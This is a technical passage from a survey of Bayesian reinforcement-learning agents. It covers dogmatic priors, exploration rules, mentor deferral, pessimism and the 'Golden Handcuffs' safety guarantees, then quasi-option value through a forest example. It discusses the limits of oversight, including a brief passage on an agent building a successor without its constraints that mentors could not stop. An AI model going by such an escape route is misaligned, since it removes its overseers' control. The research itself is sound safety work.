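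The phase in which operators force the agent's actions can also be seen as a choice of reference machine, an idea from a mailing-list exchange that included the researcher Abram Demski. A universal prior is still universal after an update, so the updated prior can be regarded as the prior of a new reference machine. On this view, the operators choose the new machine by deciding which actions to force, and it keeps the old machine's bias about everything they leave out.

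*From AGI to ASI* suggests a similar remedy, which is to collect as much data as possible from interesting sources and train an approximate universal predictor on it. Such data can include accidents and experiments that no operator would repeat. The survey warns, however, that observing others may not be enough to learn how to make decisions, because it may not reveal what causes what. The data also don't include the results of actions that nobody has taken.

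In one case from the LessWrong discussion, two theories of physics fit all observations so far. An experiment could decide between them, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is. The operators of a learning phase would have to judge that probability themselves, from their own prior.

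## Corrections by forced exploration, mentors and built-in pessimism

Instead of relying on operators, an agent can follow a rule that forces it to explore even when exploring doesn't look worthwhile. Several such agents provably overcome a dogmatic prior in the long run. But the same rules also lead them into traps, so later designs leave exploration to a mentor (a trusted human or machine that chooses some of the agent's actions) or make the agent pessimistic about anything new.

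### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended it to agents that may face any environment in a countable class. The agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs.
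2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update its beliefs on everything it has seen, and draw again.

Within each interval, the agent acts as if it were certain of the environment it drew. A threat of hell therefore affects its behaviour only when it draws an environment that contains the threat.

In the four-environment version of the dogmatic prior, the punishing twins make a Bayes-optimal agent pull lever β forever. A Thompson sampler still draws the generous environment once in 20 draws on average, despite its weight of only 0.05, and then pulls α. With 22 steps between draws, the first pull of α comes after about 420 steps on average. If the true environment is the generous one, that pull gives a reward of 1, which refutes both twins, and a few more pulls nearly rule out the stingy environment.

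Leike and colleagues prove that in every environment in the class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value tends to zero. The proof relies on the agent's belief in the true environment never fading to zero, so the agent keeps drawing that environment and learns everything about that environment's optimal policy. The agent also tests any false environment that would offer something better whenever it draws that environment. The convergence holds only on average over possible histories, and in any one history the gap may widen again when the agent draws a false environment and follows that environment's policy for a whole interval.

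The result holds for any positive prior weights, but it does not bound how much reward the agent loses along the way. Traps rule out small regret in general, as Leike notes. In recoverable environments, however, Thompson sampling keeps regret small relative to the agent's lifetime, under mild conditions on the discounting.

### Exploring for information: BayesExp and Inq

Two other agents decide when to explore by asking how much they would learn. They measure this by information gain, which compares the agent's weights before and after an observation:

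information gain = Σ (new weight) × log₂(new weight / old weight)

In the dogmatic four-environment example, one pull of α has an expected information gain of about 0.30 bits, and a pull of β has none. The high probability of hell lowers the expected reward from α, but the result is still informative. An agent that explores for information will therefore pull α to test whether it leads to hell, while a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling β to avoid the risk.

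BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike later revised, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. When the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it switches to the most informative policy it can find for about one effective horizon. Cohen and colleagues explain why this makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal. If the prior has finite entropy, identifying the true environment takes a finite number of bits on average, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. Its bursts of exploration become rarer, and between them it has roughly accurate beliefs about the results of every course of action.

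The same three researchers, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, had earlier introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Inq considers exploratory plans of every length, called "expeditions". At each step, it takes the next action of an m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expedition's expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It chooses again at every step, so it completes an expedition only if it happens to choose that expedition every time.

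Long expeditions are therefore rare. In Lattimore and Hutter's example with the levers "up" and "down", only the third "down" in a row reveals the better reward. The limit for a three-step expedition is 1/36 per step, so Inq completes one at most about once in 47,000 attempts, unless other expeditions happen to recommend the same actions. But Inq keeps exploring as long as there is something left to learn, so it meets the strong standard in every computable environment.

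A simpler random rule would not be enough. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and a lever gives a reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent explores at only one of these steps in its whole life (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1), so it may well never find the reward. Inq keeps exploring for as long as it has something to learn about such steps.

Inq's guarantee requires a horizon that stays bounded, as under geometric discounting, and a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues ensure finite entropy by making the prior's weights fall slightly faster with program length than AIXI's do. If both conditions hold, any positive weight on the true environment is enough.

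A strong bias still delays learning. Suppose Inq's exploration probability is 0.1 times the information gain, and it uses only one-step expeditions. In the four-environment example, it has about a 3% chance of pulling α at each step. If the two ordinary environments each have a weight of only one in a million, the expected information gain from α falls to about 0.000026 bits, and Inq takes about 400,000 steps on average to try it.

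### AIQI and the weights of its prior

Kim and Lee prove a similar result for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability τ, it instead picks an action uniformly at random. With probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen tolerance of the best attainable value, if τ is small enough and the predictions are fine-grained enough. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, the proof requires τ to be at most 0.001.

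This guarantee holds however AIQI's prior distributes its weights, as long as the prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives some weight to the correct predictor of AIQI's own future rewards. This condition is hard to meet because the correct predictor depends on what AIQI will do, which depends on its prior. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that also lets a version of AIXI fit inside its own class. Their theorem gives no time limit, so a bad prior can delay good behaviour for an arbitrarily long time.

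AIQI may also benefit less than AIXI from a learning phase in which an operator chooses the actions. It learns how much reward follows each action if the operator continues to act afterwards, which may differ from the reward if AIQI took over. Kim and Lee construct a class of environments in which AIQI fails for this reason, although AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same experience.

With two available actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each at least once every 2,000 steps on average. If one of them is entering the hatch from the earlier example, the robot will soon fall down the shaft.

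### Why such agents end up destroyed

The four-environment example has the same problem. If the true environment is one of the punishing twins, pulling α leads to hell. The Thompson sampler still draws the generous environment once in 20 draws on average, so its chance of getting through 100 draws without pulling α is only about 0.6%.

Cohen and colleagues show that this is unavoidable for any agent that meets the strong standard. They assume that the true environment contains no accessible heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, whatever it does. Rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill most of the agent's horizon.

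The main tool is the Try Everything lemma, which covers any situation that a program can recognise and that recurs forever. For any computable policy and any number of steps m, the agent will, with probability 1, follow the policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single action. Suppose a robot stands beside a hatch infinitely often but jumps in only n times, and climbs out each time.

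1. Let ν be an environment that copies the true one until jump n + 1 and then gives reward 1 forever. A program can compute ν, so the agent's guarantee must hold in ν too.
2. The robot never makes jump n + 1, so ν and the true environment look the same to it. Since there is no heaven in the true environment, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
3. In ν, jumping is worth 1 every time the robot stands beside the hatch. The gap between its value and the best attainable value therefore never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

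The proof extends to longer sequences of actions by adding one step at a time. These agents must keep trying everything because something they haven't tested might lead to heaven. AIXI fails the standard because it ignores that possibility.

The destruction theorem follows from the lemma. An event is accessible infinitely often if some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from some recurring situation, causes it with at least a fixed positive probability. By the lemma, the agent tries this policy infinitely often. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened after 1,000 separate attempts is about 0.004%, and this tends to zero with more attempts. Every event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. A similar theorem applies to agents that meet only the weak standard, but it covers only situations that take up a lasting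 share of their time.

The most important event is the agent's own destruction. If the agent is not destroyed, its destruction must become inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, which may take away even a patient's pens. An agent with no opportunity to destroy itself has likely lost most of its other abilities too. The theorem doesn't depend on how destruction is defined, because it applies to every event that an agent could cause in this way.

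Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even if a heaven is available. They still count as asymptotically optimal after they fall into a trap. Exploration removes the prior's bias but doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children, where parents keep a child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible harm until the child knows enough to judge what is too dangerous to try.

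### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its own beliefs. It may instead let its mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from watching. It measures this expected learning as information gain about both the environment and the mentor's policy, over periods of different lengths.

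Mentee has two guarantees, which hold with probability 1 if its horizon is bounded and its priors have finite entropy and include the true environment and the mentor's true policy:

- The probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero.
- In the long run, the value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy.

Both follow because Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would gain an infinite amount. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it correctly estimates the value of the mentor's policy, so it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

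The mentor's actions determine which false beliefs Mentee loses. Suppose Mentee has a dogmatic prior that favours standing still. Mentee rules out the punishing environment as soon as the mentor moves the robot and it receives a reward. But if the mentor never opens a certain door, Mentee can falsely fear that door forever. The second guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that Mentee matches the mentor.

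The guarantees also don't prevent Mentee from acting on false hopes. Its ordinary steps are Bayes-optimal, so a robot that believes with 90% probability that the hatch leads to heaven will still enter it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that although Mentee explores safely, it could still destroy itself by generalising poorly.

They tested Mentee in mazes like those of Aslanides and colleagues, except that dispensers gave a reward of 1 and each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

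The mentor's knowledge of the traps gave Mentee a large advantage over the other agents, which had no mentor. The comparison also left out a plain Bayes-optimal agent, which might have avoided many traps by exploring less. The experiment shows that a little safe guidance can help an agent more than thorough exploration in a dangerous maze, but it doesn't measure how much of Mentee's success came from its rule for when to defer.

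### Pessimism about unprecedented events

A mentor can prevent reckless exploration, but the agent may still act recklessly because it trusts a false model. To address this, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the average over environments with a worst case. The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent lists environments from the most to the least probable until their combined weight exceeds β. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across the listed environments.

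Whether the robot at the hatch enters depends on β. The robot assigns 90% probability to the environment η, in which the hatch leads to heaven. With β = 0.85, the list contains only η, and the robot enters. With β = 0.95, the list must also include environments from the remaining 10%. If one of these gives reward 0 forever in the shaft, entering has a worst-case value of 0, and the robot keeps cleaning as long as every listed environment gives some reward for cleaning.

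A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one environment and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever every option has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring tends to zero, if the true rewards always exceed some positive minimum.

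Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. It applies if the agent's class of environments is rich enough to include a variant μ_E of the true environment μ. The variant copies μ until E happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

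where w(μ_E) is the prior weight of the variant. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof has three steps:

1. As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E predict the same percepts, so the ratio between their weights stays constant.
2. The weight of the true environment rarely falls far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/100 of its starting value, for example, is at most 1/100. The weight of μ_E is therefore also unlikely to fall far, and if β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays on the agent's list.
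3. While μ_E is on the list, any policy whose next action causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses something better or, if there is nothing better, defers to the mentor.

The designer doesn't need to know what E is or recognise it when it happens. But the bound can require extreme pessimism. If μ_E has a weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999999, so the agent has to consider all but a hundred-millionth of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose actions for a long initial period can raise the weight of the true environment, and with it that of μ_E, before the agent takes over.

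The variant μ_E works exactly like the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, except that it doesn't punish departures from an arbitrary policy. The pessimistic agent is designed to treat any event that has never happened before as a possible trap, if the event is simple enough for its model class. When the mentor does something new without harm, the agent stops treating it as a possible trap.

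A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However close β is to 1, the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. It is free to do this because neither action is unprecedented.

### Golden Handcuffs

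Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an ordinary Bayes-optimal policy by widening the range of rewards the agent believes possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments that give rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent has learned to expect rewards near 1, it believes that trying something new could gain it little and might lose it a lot.

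Suppose L is 1,000 and a robot expects a reward of 0.8 per step from cleaning. A new plan gives reward 1 forever if it works and −1,000 forever if it fails. The plan is better than cleaning only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 5,000.

The same leverage can overcome a false hope. Suppose the robot still gives 90% probability to heaven in the hatch. If the ordinary mixture ξ, which has the other 10%, gives a probability of just over 0.2% to rewards of −1,000 in the hatch, entering is worth less than 0.8 and the robot stays out. If rewards had the usual range from 0 to 1, no forecast by ξ could change the robot's decision.

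One or more mentors share control with the agent. A mentor acts in two cases:

- If the value of the best available policy, according to the agent's beliefs, is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the safety trigger.
- Otherwise, at step t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over with probability t^(−1/3) and acts for (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

In all other cases, the agent follows its own Bayes-optimal policy, which the paper calls the optimising policy. With γ = 0.9, random exploration puts a mentor in control for about 19% of steps around step one million and about 3% around step one billion. The safety trigger is expected to hold for at most (L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w(μ)) steps over the agent's lifetime. For L = 1,000 and a true environment with a 100-bit program, this limit is about 690,000 steps.

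#### Why the agent isn't the first to cause a simple event

The safety guarantee covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. Like Cohen and Hutter's proof, theirs uses environments that punish a new event:

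1. Combine any program for an environment with a program that watches the history for E. The combined program copies the first one until E happens and then gives −L forever.
2. The combined program is only about K(E) bits longer than the original. At the moment E first happens, the agent therefore gives these environments a total probability of at least 2^(1 − K(E) − C), whatever its earlier experience.
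3. No reward exceeds 1, so the agent's value at that moment is at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(1 − K(E) − C). If L is as large as the theorem requires, this is below −1.
4. The optimising policy acts only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it never chooses an action that causes E.

These environments are already in AIXI's class. When rewards range from 0 to 1, they have little effect because equally simple exceptions that lead to heaven roughly cancel them out. If L is 10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of −L lowers the expected value by about 10, while an equal chance of heaven raises it by at most about a millionth.

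The agent may need more than one precedent. If L is 1,000 times the minimum in the theorem, the mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the optimising policy can do so. The constant C also depends on the reference machine. If a designer's machine makes ordinary programs longer, C can rise by about the same number of bits, and each extra bit doubles the required L. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that C exists but don't calculate it, so a designer can't tell from the theorem how large L has to be.

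#### How long it takes to match the best mentor

The other guarantee compares the agent with its best mentor, leaving aside mentors that it almost never selects. The agent's shortfall at each step is the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds its own. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3) ln T, so the average per step tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter's earlier agent had no such rate.

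The bound depends on the prior only through ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the weight of the true environment. This term is about 69 for an environment with a 100-bit program. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 divides the weight by 200, which adds only 5.3 to the term. Mentors explore at random times whether or not the agent expects punishment, so a dogmatic prior makes little difference to the guarantee.

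The value of L matters far more. With a single mentor, the largest term in the bound is

4(L + 2)² ln(1/w(μ)) × T^(2/3)

Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of squares can never exceed T, and the bound is informative only once it falls below T. With L = 1,000 and a 100-bit environment, that takes about 2 × 10²⁵ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The number of steps grows with the sixth power of L, and if K(E) and C were 100 bits each, the safety theorem would require L to be at least 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The two guarantees are therefore hard to use together, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether designers can find a workable balance.

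#### What the handcuffs don't solve

The agent is incomputable, and no program can decide in every case whether the safety trigger holds. Cohen and Hutter's version for events that are quick to recognise is computable in principle but very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate the agent, because recent research links these networks' success to a similar preference for simple explanations.

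The agent treats good and bad novelty alike. For example, if no mentor can cure a certain disease, and a short program can recognise a cure in the agent's history, then an L large enough to cover this event also prevents the optimising policy from being the first to find a cure. More capable mentors would let the agent do more, but designers would have to show that those mentors are safe.

The safety theorem doesn't restrict what the mentors do. They need to know a safe action when they take control, but they don't have to recognise every dangerous plan. Knowing a safe action may still be difficult, because a mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent or another mentor has created, and a policy that would be safe if followed from the start may not be safe when adopted at that point.

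Finally, the agent might build a successor without its own constraints. The theorem rules this out only if a short enough program can detect from the history that such a successor has been built, and no mentor has built one before. If either condition fails, a mentor could take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor.

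## How the prior decides which options the agent keeps open

A mentor or a wide reward range protects an agent by discouraging it from trying anything new on its own. A designer could instead give the agent a reason to avoid any action that permanently removes choices. Whether the agent needs such a reason depends on how much it already values those choices. Economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out a measure of this value in the 1970s.

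### Quasi-option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how uncertainty about environmental costs should affect a decision to develop land. A planner can't undo the development, but a planner who waits may learn what the land is worth in its natural state. Anyone who ignores this prospect of learning undervalues preservation by an amount Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

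The definition compares two planners who both keep the land for now. One will choose what to do next after learning more, while the other has to fix the next choice in advance. Let K be the later reward from keeping the land and C the later reward from converting it. If E stands for the expected value, then

quasi-option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

This amount is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice that looked best beforehand. It is zero if nothing the planner could learn would change that choice.

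The prospect of learning therefore never weakens the case for keeping the land if the choice is all or nothing and the information arrives by itself. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A forest that may contain a valuable plant

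In a constructed example of this calculation, an agent manages a forest for two periods and maximises its total undiscounted reward. Clearing the forest for farmland is irreversible and yields 0.6 per period. Keeping the forest yields 0.5 in the first period and lets researchers find out, before the second, whether it contains a valuable medicinal plant. Keeping it in the second period yields 1 if the plant is there, which has probability p, and 0.2 otherwise. The agent can still clear the forest after learning the result.

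Suppose p is 0.5. The agent compares these values:

- Clearing now is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.
- Keeping the forest and using the research result is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3.
- Keeping the forest and fixing the second choice in advance is worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1.

The quasi-option value is 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. A planner who ignores the research compares 1.1 with 1.2 and mistakenly clears the forest.

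*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes Arrow and Fisher's measure as a shadow tax that corrects this mistake. A tax of 0.2 lowers the value of clearing from 1.2 to 1.0, so even a planner who ignores the research keeps the forest. The tax still allows some irreversible actions. If clearing yielded 0.7 per period, it would be worth 1.4 now, while keeping the forest would be worth 1.35 even with the research, so the agent should clear it.

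### Why a Bayes-optimal agent already counts it

AIXI computes E[max(K, C)] as it plans over its tree of possible futures, because it finds the best action to follow each possible percept before averaging over the percepts. With the beliefs in the example, it gets 1.3 and keeps the forest without calculating a quasi-option value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites Freeman and colleagues for the same conclusion about human planners. Someone who already plans each decision around what they will learn doesn't need a separate figure for quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this value isn't an additional benefit if the analyst has already accounted for the prospect of learning.

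Adding the quasi-option value to the value of keeping the forest would count the same benefit twice. Suppose p is 0.2. Keeping the forest is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.18, while clearing it is worth 1.2. The quasi-option value is 0.08. An agent that added this to the 1.18 would get 1.26 and keep the forest, losing 0.02 on average.

### The same forest under three priors

The expected values in this calculation come from the agent's prior, so a bad prior produces a bad quasi-option value even if the agent calculates it correctly.

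To show this, suppose there is also a probability q that the soil is barren, in which case farmland yields no reward. The researchers study only the plants, so their result gives no information about the soil. The table compares three agents, each Bayes-optimal under its own prior.

| | Well-informed agent | Reckless agent | Fearful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the plant is there (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
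| Belief that the soil is barren (q) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Value of clearing now | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Value of keeping, using the research | 1.3 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Value of keeping, ignoring the research | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| What the agent does | Keeps the forest and clears it if there is no plant | Clears at once | Never clears |

Suppose half of such forests actually contain the plant and the soil is always good. The well-informed agent earns 1.3 on average and the reckless agent 1.2. The fearful agent earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, because it keeps the forest even when the plant isn't there.

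A shadow tax based on the reckless agent's own beliefs would not stop it from clearing the forest. The tax would be 0.04, which lowers the value of clearing from 1.2 to 1.16, still more than the 1.1 from keeping the forest without using the research.

Economic estimates depend on assumed probabilities in the same way. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) examined a partly hypothetical case in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a botanical search had found a perennial wild relative of maize. Breeders might use it to breed a perennial crop, but only if nobody had developed the land first. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving the area would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion.

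The expected future benefit was about $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. The quasi-option value was still $0.33 billion, so immediate development would be right only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that. With a 2.5% chance of a benefit and everything else unchanged, the quasi-option value falls to about $0.07 billion.

Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking decision makers how much they would pay to learn the future benefits in time, if they keep the land for now. The three agents in the forest example would answer 0.2, 0.04 and 0. We can infer what each agent believes from its answer, but not whether those beliefs are right.

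### Other definitions of option value

Economists use several similar terms, some of which give different amounts for the same decision. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment. For the well-informed agent, waiting is worth 1.3 and the best immediate commitment, clearing now, is worth 1.2, so this definition gives 0.1 instead of 0.2.

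Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's measure from the value of information in the whole decision. The two differ for the reckless agent. The research would be worth 0.04 to the agent if it kept the forest, but is worth nothing to it because it plans to clear the forest immediately, with or without the research.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the value of being able to convert the land later without having learned anything. He calls the latter the simple option value. According to his rule, the agent should clear the forest now only if

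(value of clearing now) − (value of never clearing) > quasi-option value + simple option value

For the reckless agent, never clearing is worth 0.5 + 0.28 = 0.78, which is 0.42 less than clearing now. The simple option value is 1.1 − 0.78 = 0.32, and adding the quasi-option value of 0.04 gives 0.36. Since this is less than 0.42, the agent clears the forest. It values the option to wait, mainly because it could still clear the forest next period, but not enough to give up the extra 0.1 that farmland yields in the first period.

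For the well-informed agent, the left-hand side is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.2, so it waits. In both cases, the rule gives the same choice as the agent's own plan because both are based on the same beliefs.

### Keeping an option without being willing to use it

The well-informed agent and the fearful agent behave identically in the first period, and at the end of it both still have a forest they could clear. They differ only if the researchers find no plant. The well-informed agent then clears the forest for 0.6. The fearful agent expects 0.2 from keeping the forest and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 from clearing it, so it keeps it.

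The fearful agent's quasi-option value is zero because neither research result would change what it does. This holds whenever q is above two thirds. If q were 0.6, clearing would be worth 0.24 after bad news, and the agent would use its option.

An agent without fear would also have a quasi-option value of zero if it were certain the plant was there, because it would already know it was going to keep the forest. With good soil, the quasi-option value is highest at p = 0.5, where the agent is exactly undecided about what it would do without the research.

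Fear can also make an agent give up options. Suppose the well-informed agent comes to believe that a standing forest has a 30% chance of burning down in the first period, which would leave it with no reward in either period. Keeping the forest is now worth 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, and clearing it is still worth 1.2, so the agent clears it. If the fire risk is imaginary, the agent has needlessly given up the option to keep the forest.

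Sometimes every choice closes some options, so a general preference for keeping options open can't determine what an agent should do. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where spending on emission controls commits resources that nobody can recover, but postponing the controls can allow irreversible warming. The planner has to judge which loss would be worse and how probable each one is.

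### Giving up an option without an error of reasoning

The reckless agent clears the forest before the researchers finish their study, even though it knows they would report the result if it waited and knows how it could use that result. With good soil, keeping the forest is worth 1.1 + 0.4p and clearing it is worth 1.2, so the agent should keep the forest if p is above 0.25. At p = 0.1, it correctly concludes that waiting is not worthwhile.

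The agent also learns nothing afterwards that would make it doubt its decision. The farmland yields 0.6 in each period, as the agent forecast, and the agent never finds out whether the plant was there. A small difference in the prior can have a permanent effect, since an agent with p = 0.26 keeps the forest and one with p = 0.24 destroys it.

The loss here averages only 0.1 over two periods. If the plant kept yielding a reward of 1 per period for another 98 periods, the reckless agent would lose far more. But an agent that knew this would include those periods in its plan and keep the forest even at p = 0.1. It would wrongly give up the forest only if p were much smaller. The more future reward an option offers, the more extreme the prior has to be before the agent gives it up.

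### When only conversion reveals the answer

In the forest example, the agent can get the researchers' result without clearing any land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where the planner can get the information only by developing the land. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but how much is worthwhile depends on how much is needed to get the information.

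The fearful agent's doubt about the soil is of this kind. It can't learn whether the soil is barren without clearing some trees. With only a choice between clearing everything and clearing nothing, it never tests its belief. Suppose that it can instead clear a tenth of the forest, that rewards are proportional to area and that this small plot reveals the quality of all the soil. By its own beliefs, the plan is worth the following:

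- In the first period, the plot is worth 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and the remaining forest pays 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- In the second period, the plot is again worth 0.018.
- If the soil is good, each unit of remaining forest is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 in the second period. If it is barren, each unit is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With a 30% chance of good soil, the average is 0.388, and nine tenths of this is about 0.349.

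The total is about 0.835, compared with 0.78 for leaving the whole forest alone, so the agent clears the plot. The soil is in fact good, so the agent no longer expects bad soil and can clear the rest when there is no plant. Its average reward rises from 1.1 to 1.29.

The experiment is worthwhile for the fearful agent only if it clears less than about a fifth of the forest. This limit also depends on the agent's prior, and under a prior that resembles the dogmatic one, no plot is small enough. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that felling a single tree makes all future reward 0, including reward from the remaining forest. Clearing a tenth is then worth only about 0.34, so the agent leaves the forest alone and keeps its false belief.

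### Whether Bayesian planning is enough

These examples test the claim that a fully Bayesian agent needs no separate reason to keep its options open. The argument is that a Bayes-optimal plan already has the highest expected reward under the agent's beliefs, including reward gained by using later information. A separate reason that led the agent to choose a worse plan would lower this expected reward.

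This is a good argument about the reward the agent will really get only if the agent considers the right class of environments, gives them sound weights, maximises the right reward and plans exactly. AIXI is assumed to plan exactly, and its class contains every computable environment, but neither guarantees that its weights are sound or that its reward is what the designer wanted.

#### The right class

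An agent can't count the value of an option if it considers no environment in which the option is useful. Suppose one agent gives the plant a probability of 0.1 and another doesn't consider it, so its probability is 0. Both agents clear the forest immediately if nothing intervenes.

Now suppose a free survey before the first choice finds signs of the plant, which are nine times as likely if the plant is there. This raises the first agent's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so its p becomes 0.5 and it keeps the forest. The other agent's p stays at 0, and it clears the forest.

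AIXI's class removes this problem in any computable world, but not in a world that contains another agent like AIXI.

#### Sound weights

Each of the three agents does best when its own prior is true. The table gives the average reward each agent's policy earns under different facts about the forest.

| True probabilities | Well-informed agent | Reckless agent | Fearful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, q = 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
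| p = 0.1, q = 0 | 1.14 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| p = 0.1, q = 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The agent in the first column is well informed only if the first row is true. But its policy of waiting and then acting on the news always earns within 0.06 of the best of the three, while each of the others can fall short by 0.42. This supports keeping options open when the weights are doubtful, provided that the agent is willing to use those options and that it loses little by waiting. Here, it loses only 0.1 in the first period.

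The dogmatic prior shows that AIXI's definition doesn't ensure that its weights are sound. Waiting for more experience may not solve the problem either, because the value of an irreversible choice often depends on the distant future. Ebtekar and Cohen note that under a prior like Solomonoff's, an agent's confidence that no future reward will be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. The agent typically becomes confident about the near future much sooner.

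#### The right reward

An agent values an option only for the reward it might bring. Suppose the forest also supplies a village with water, worth 0.3 per period to the villagers, but the designer left this out of the reward. Suppose too that the agent knows the true probabilities, p = 0.1 and q = 0. It clears the forest, because the expected reward is 1.2 for clearing and 1.14 for keeping it.

If the water counted, keeping the forest for the first period would be worth

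(0.5 + 0.3) + 0.1 × (1 + 0.3) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.47

The agent's beliefs and planning are perfect, yet its choice loses 0.27 by the standard that includes the villagers. Ebtekar and Cohen compare a strict reward maximiser to a genie that grants wishes literally, because designers find it hard to specify everything they want.

Evidence from economics suggests that such omissions can matter more than quasi-option value itself. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect mattered considerably less than how they valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world and how fast they expected forests to become more valuable as they grew scarcer.

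A designer could make the agent uncertain about the correct reward and let it learn more later. The agent would then have a Bayesian reason to keep the forest in case the water mattered. The strength of this reason would depend on the probability the agent gave to the water mattering, so the designer would again have to choose a prior.

#### Exact planning

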